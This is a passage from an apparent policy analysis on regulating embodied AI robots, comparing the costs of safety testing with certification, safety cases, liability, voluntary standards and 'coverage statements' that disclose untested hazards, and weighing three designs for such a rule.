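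### Who would bear the cost?

Failure-First has published a cost estimate for each layer.

| Layer | Estimated cost in US dollars | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 to 50 per run | Answers from a grading model |
| Action | 500 to 5,000 | A prototype grader for robot commands |
| Physical | 15,000 to 170,000 per area of use | Simulated environments, real robots and expert advice on harm |

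These figures are very rough, and Failure-First does not show how it reached them. The units also differ, so adding the rows does not give the price of testing a robot. Even within the physical layer, the low estimates for the three components add up to $17,000, not $15,000.

More importantly, the table shows the cost of running the tests, but a coverage statement only requires the maker to report them. Judging by the US vehicle regulator's figures, describing operating conditions and test methods costs roughly $13,500. That is $675 per robot for a firm that sells 20 robots and about $7 per robot for a firm that sells 2,000. If the law also required physical tests at Failure-First's highest estimate, the small firm would pay another $8,500 per robot and the large one another $85.

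Small firms have a serious objection to compulsory physical tests but only a modest one to the disclosure form, which might even save them some work. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that buyers lack a consistent way to judge how well suppliers manage data, which slows purchases, and suggest a common pack of evidence. Similarly, a small integrator that now answers a different safety questionnaire from each customer could send them all the same form.

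Governments can also share the cost of testing. Singapore has a national facility where firms can test how robots work with lifts and buildings, and Failure-First suggests shared physical testbeds. A facility with dummies and loaded shelves would be a better way to help small makers than an exemption from the rule, because their robots can crush a hand as easily as a large maker's.

### How it compares with the alternatives

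| Measure | What it achieves that the others do not | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and certification | Keeps a robot off the market until it passes | A pass does not reveal what the tests left out |
| Safety case | Explains why the evidence is good enough for a particular use | Buyers cannot easily compare two makers |
| Liability | Pays injured people | It applies only after someone is hurt |
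| Voluntary standards | Let firms agree on terms and methods before a law exists | Firms can ignore them |
| Coverage statement | Lets buyers compare the gaps | It does not show whether the robot is safe |

**Compulsory testing and certification.** Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require embodied AI systems to pass safety evaluations before public use. The requirements would vary with risk, so a children's toy would face different tests from a self-driving limousine. Makers would also publish a model card covering training, benchmark results, intended uses and safety measures, and auditors could check on the makers. As a stricter option, governments could allow only robots "quantifiably proven safe".

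Certification would protect people who never read a form, so it is the better policy if the tests work. Perlo and colleagues concede that there are few reliable benchmarks and that existing consumer-safety laboratories could not realistically evaluate these systems. Failure-First makes the more basic objection that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. A robot that can hand over a kitchen knife can also stab someone, so certifying it once before deployment is not enough. This is a good reason to limit where each robot may work and to retest it, but not to abandon certification.

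In the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 people died, Britain began requiring offshore oil operators to argue in a safety case that their installations were safe enough. Unlike a coverage statement, a safety case for the warehouse robot would have to explain why a laser scanner and 60 trials were enough to protect the kneeling worker.

Safety cases can hide gaps. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and had not made this clear to its customer. A coverage statement at the front would have shown how much work was unfinished. Safety cases and coverage statements therefore work well together, although a full safety case for every cheap robot would probably cost too much.

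Grossman's paper suggests how liability could partly replace disclosure. A seller that cannot easily prove its product's quality can offer a warranty, and a buyer with a complete warranty does not need to know the quality. A seller that offers less than a complete warranty reveals that it expects failures. Similarly, a robot maker that promised to pay for every injury would show that it trusted its own tests.

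Injuries don't fit this model well. Money does not restore a crushed hand, and a small maker may go bankrupt before it pays. Grossman also assumes that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, but a warehouse company can make an accident more likely by removing a barrier or overloading a shelf. Perlo and colleagues add that it is often unclear whether to blame the person who gave the last instruction, the software developer or the manufacturer. They worry that relying heavily on product liability could deter firms from building useful robots. A coverage statement would at least give a court a record of what the maker knew it had not tested.

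**Voluntary standards.** In a white paper, ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore propose that certificates cover only a specific use, such as work in a hospital ward or on a loading dock, and that testing continue after sale. They also suggest a five-level scale for how rigorously makers have verified their systems, because buyers cannot currently tell a hobby-grade robot from one that is safe for industry. The white paper is based partly on a July 2025 workshop with more than 140 industry representatives.

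This approach can start before any parliament passes a law. TechNode Global reports that Singapore has agreed to work on early AI standards with the standards bodies of Britain, South Korea, Australia and Canada. That work could also produce the list of hazards that a coverage statement needs. But firms with the worst coverage have the least reason to adopt a voluntary standard, so the standard would work better as a basis for a coverage rule than as a substitute for one.

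### Three ways to write the rule

| Design | What the maker must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | Fill in the form, even if every entry is "not tested" | It can sell an untested robot legally |
| "Test or explain why not" | Test each listed hazard or give an acceptable reason | Someone must judge the reasons |
| Disclosure with a minimum | Fill in the form, and test certain hazards if the robot works near people | Someone must define the tests and "near people" |

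Disclosure alone is inexpensive and requires no agreement about test methods. It would suit robots that work behind barriers and are sold to firms with safety engineers, but it would do little for a family or a pedestrian, who cannot interpret gaps in evaluation coverage or add safeguards.

"Test or explain why not" resembles the "comply or explain" rule that British listed companies have followed since the 1990s, which lets a company depart from a governance code if it tells its shareholders why. A test-or-explain rule would put pressure on the invented maker of the warehouse robot, which gave seven reasons for its gaps in testing. One reason, "trials planned for next year," does not explain why the maker has to sell the robot this year. Two others were that its simulator had no loaded shelves and could not represent heat, but the maker could have tested the robot with a real loaded shelf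 and a real heater. Relying on the laser scanner might be acceptable if the maker had tested the scanner.

A regulator would need engineers to read these reasons. New York's inspectors missed most of the problems in posted bias audits, which were simpler documents. If nobody competent read the reasons, makers would soon copy one another's excuses. A published list of acceptable reasons would make the work easier.

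The third design requires some tests no matter what reasons the maker gives for skipping them. Failure-First calls text and action tests together the "minimum honest evaluation" for embodied AI, but a robot could meet that standard without moving. For a robot that works near people, it would make more sense to start with hazards that engineers already know how to test physically: dropping a load, hitting someone, trapping someone and driving into someone. Completing 300 trials of each without a failure, at ten minutes a trial, would take 200 hours, or five working weeks.

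A minimum of this size would catch robots that nobody had seriously tested, but it would not prove that the others were safe. It would only show that each failure rate was probably below 1 per cent, which at 200 handovers a day could still mean two dropped boxes. Subtler hazards, such as mixing bleach with ammonia, could fall under "test or explain why not" until better methods exist. Combining the two rules seems the best option. The law would need to count a robot as working near people if they can reach it in normal use. Otherwise, makers would describe their robots as fenced off and leave customers to install the fence.

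Singapore already applies minimum requirements in some places. Smart Cities World's *Singapore to test physical AI in Punggol Digital District* reports that robots in a public testbed there must meet safety standards and stay within defined operating limits. Self-driving shuttles in the same district must carry safety operators until the vehicles meet Singapore's technical standards for autonomous vehicles, according to ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore. These rules govern where and how a machine may operate, and neither source mentions a requirement to list untested hazards.

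### Who supports each design?

None of the organisations discussed here supports disclosure alone for every robot. Failure-First comes closest, because it would accept text-layer tests and a coverage statement for warehouse robots behind barriers. But for embodied AI in general, its *Unified Theory of Embodied AI Failure* also calls for compulsory checks of robots' actions, their physical surroundings and combinations of steps.

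Nobody appears to have proposed a "test or explain why not" rule for robots under that name. Ando's card for research papers is similar in that it requires authors to declare what they did not measure, but it does not require them to explain why.

Perlo and colleagues would probably support a minimum for robots near people, since they want compulsory testing that varies with the risk. They might object that the third design does too little for other robots. They also expect industry to try to minimise government oversight, because companies can make money by selling robots quickly.

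Robot industry bodies do not seem to have taken a public position on coverage statements. The white paper is the nearest guide to their views, and it points towards voluntary standards. It reports that stakeholders are not calling for "rigid or overly prescriptive rules", although that remark concerns data governance. They want standards for connecting robots from different makers to be practical and not to dictate system design. They might accept a short form more readily than compulsory tests. ASTM International, a co-author of the paper, has an interest in the answer because it develops and publishes the kind of standards the paper recommends.
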